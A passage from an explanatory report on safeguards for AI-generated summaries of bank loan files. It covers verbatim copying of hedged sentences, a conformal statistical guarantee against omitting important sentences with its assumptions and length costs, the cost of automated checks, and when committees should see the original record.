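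The same approach can protect hedges. A program can search for words such as "about", "unverified", "appears" and "only if", and copy the sentences containing them into the summary exactly. This is safer than asking a model to preserve them. In tests by Belem and colleagues, models still distorted many statements when prompted to preserve certainty, and Zahraei and colleagues found that models sometimes altered a claim even when asked to extract it in the document's own words. The copied sentences would add little to a summary of a typical Chinese loan assessment, which contained about one tentative word.

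A list of hedges will miss doubts that officers express in other ways. For example, "The applicant could not find the tax return" contains none of the words above but is a good reason for caution. The argument for all these designs is based on how they work, so a bank would still need to measure their error rates on its own loan files.

### A statistical guarantee for important sentences

*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit how often a summary omits important sentences. The method selects sentences from the source and copies them unchanged, keeping their hedges and figures.

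A bank would apply it as follows:

1. Experts mark the important sentences in a set of n past files.
2. A model gives every sentence a score for importance.
3. For each file, a program finds the highest cut-off score that would still keep the required share of important sentences, called β.
4. The program sorts these cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the one in position k, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down and α is the failure rate the bank will accept.
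5. In each new file, the program keeps every sentence that scores at or above this cut-off.

The guarantee is:

1 − α ≤ probability that a new summary keeps at least β of the important sentences < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

Suppose the bank has nine past files and accepts a failure rate of 20%. Then k is 0.2 × 10, or 2, so the program uses the second-lowest cut-off. If a new file is no different in kind from the other nine, the cut-off it would have needed is equally likely to take any of the ten positions when all ten are ranked. The summary fails only if that cut-off is one of the lowest two, which has a probability of 2 in 10. This guarantee holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate, though poor scores make the summaries longer.

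The important assumption is exchangeability, which means that the order of the old and new files carries no information. A bank that labels files for shop loans and then summarises farm loans would violate this assumption, and a new assessment template or a recession could too.

The guarantee is also an average over all files. An overall failure rate of 20% could be 5% for salaried applicants and 50% for the self-employed. The guarantee covers only the sentences that experts would have marked as important, and two experts may disagree. With β at 80%, a summary can meet the target and still omit the guarantor. Setting β at 100% prevents such omissions in the summaries that meet the target, but makes them longer.

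### The cost in length

Kuwahara and colleagues tested the method with 100 labelled documents of each type and found that 50 could give comparable results. The next table shows how much text remained when at least 80% of summaries had to keep at least 80% of the important sentences. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the sentences.

| Type of text | Important sentences | Sentences kept |
|---|---|---|
| Company earnings calls | 10% | 63% |
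| Chinese customer service conversations | 27% | 51% |
| News articles | 10% | 74% |
| Scientific papers, selected sections | 6% | 59% |
| Conversations between doctors and patients | 81% | 86% |

The earnings calls are the closest to lending. Experts marked one sentence in ten as important, but the model could not reliably identify those sentences, so the method had to keep almost two-thirds of the text. By comparison, the summaries of company reports that Lee and colleagues tested were about 4% as long as the originals. Keeping two-thirds of the text will not reduce a 50-page file to the one page a committee may need.

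Asking a model to keep the important information produces shorter summaries, but without the guarantee. Given a target and ten examples, GPT-4o mini met the target in only 55–70% of its earnings call summaries, short of the intended 80%. Selecting sentences first and having GPT-4o mini condense them kept more of the important content than direct prompting at the same length. However, the guarantee doesn't cover the condensed version, because the model may drop or change something while condensing.

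### What the checks cost

The programs cost little to run compared with a day of an employee's time. Lin and colleagues' omission checker took 18 to 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents per summary. Having a language model score every sentence in the patient's notes cost about six times as much. Lee and colleagues' audit of two candidate summaries cost about 3 cents per company filing.

The larger burden is people's time. With the error rates in the example above, a claim checker would raise two or three flags in a memo of 20 claims, and most would be false alarms. An underwriter could probably resolve them in a few minutes if each flag pointed to the relevant passage, but would otherwise have to search the file for each one. Labelling 100 files for the statistical guarantee takes more work at the start, so it makes sense only for a bank that handles many similar loans.

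A bank can check the figures and quotations in every file against the source, since these checks take the least work. It can then use a language model to check claims and look for omissions, and have people review in detail only the facts that could change the decision, such as income, missed payments and conditions for approval.

### When the original should stay beside the summary

When an assessment is short, the original should always be kept. The Chinese loan officers' assessments take about a minute to read, and ChatGPT's versions were longer. Removing the originals would save no reading time and would discard information that helped Wu and colleagues predict default.

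Long commercial files are a harder case, because few committee members will read several hundred pages. The bank can still link each statement in the summary to its source and show the original wording of the most important passages beside the summary. These passages should include the officer's recommendation with its conditions, any hedged statement and every figure used in a lending rule. Keeping the file available elsewhere is weaker protection, because readers who see nothing wrong in a summary have little reason to open the file.

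Checking the original matters most when the application is close to a limit, where a small error can reverse the decision, or when the bank is about to refuse it, since a wrong refusal may never be discovered. In either case, the person deciding should first read the relevant parts of the original, even if the summary has passed every automatic check.

Staff can reasonably use a summary without the original record when they aren't basing a decision on it, for example to find a file or send a loan application to the right team. If the bank later uses the same summary to approve or refuse the loan, whoever decides should also see the original.
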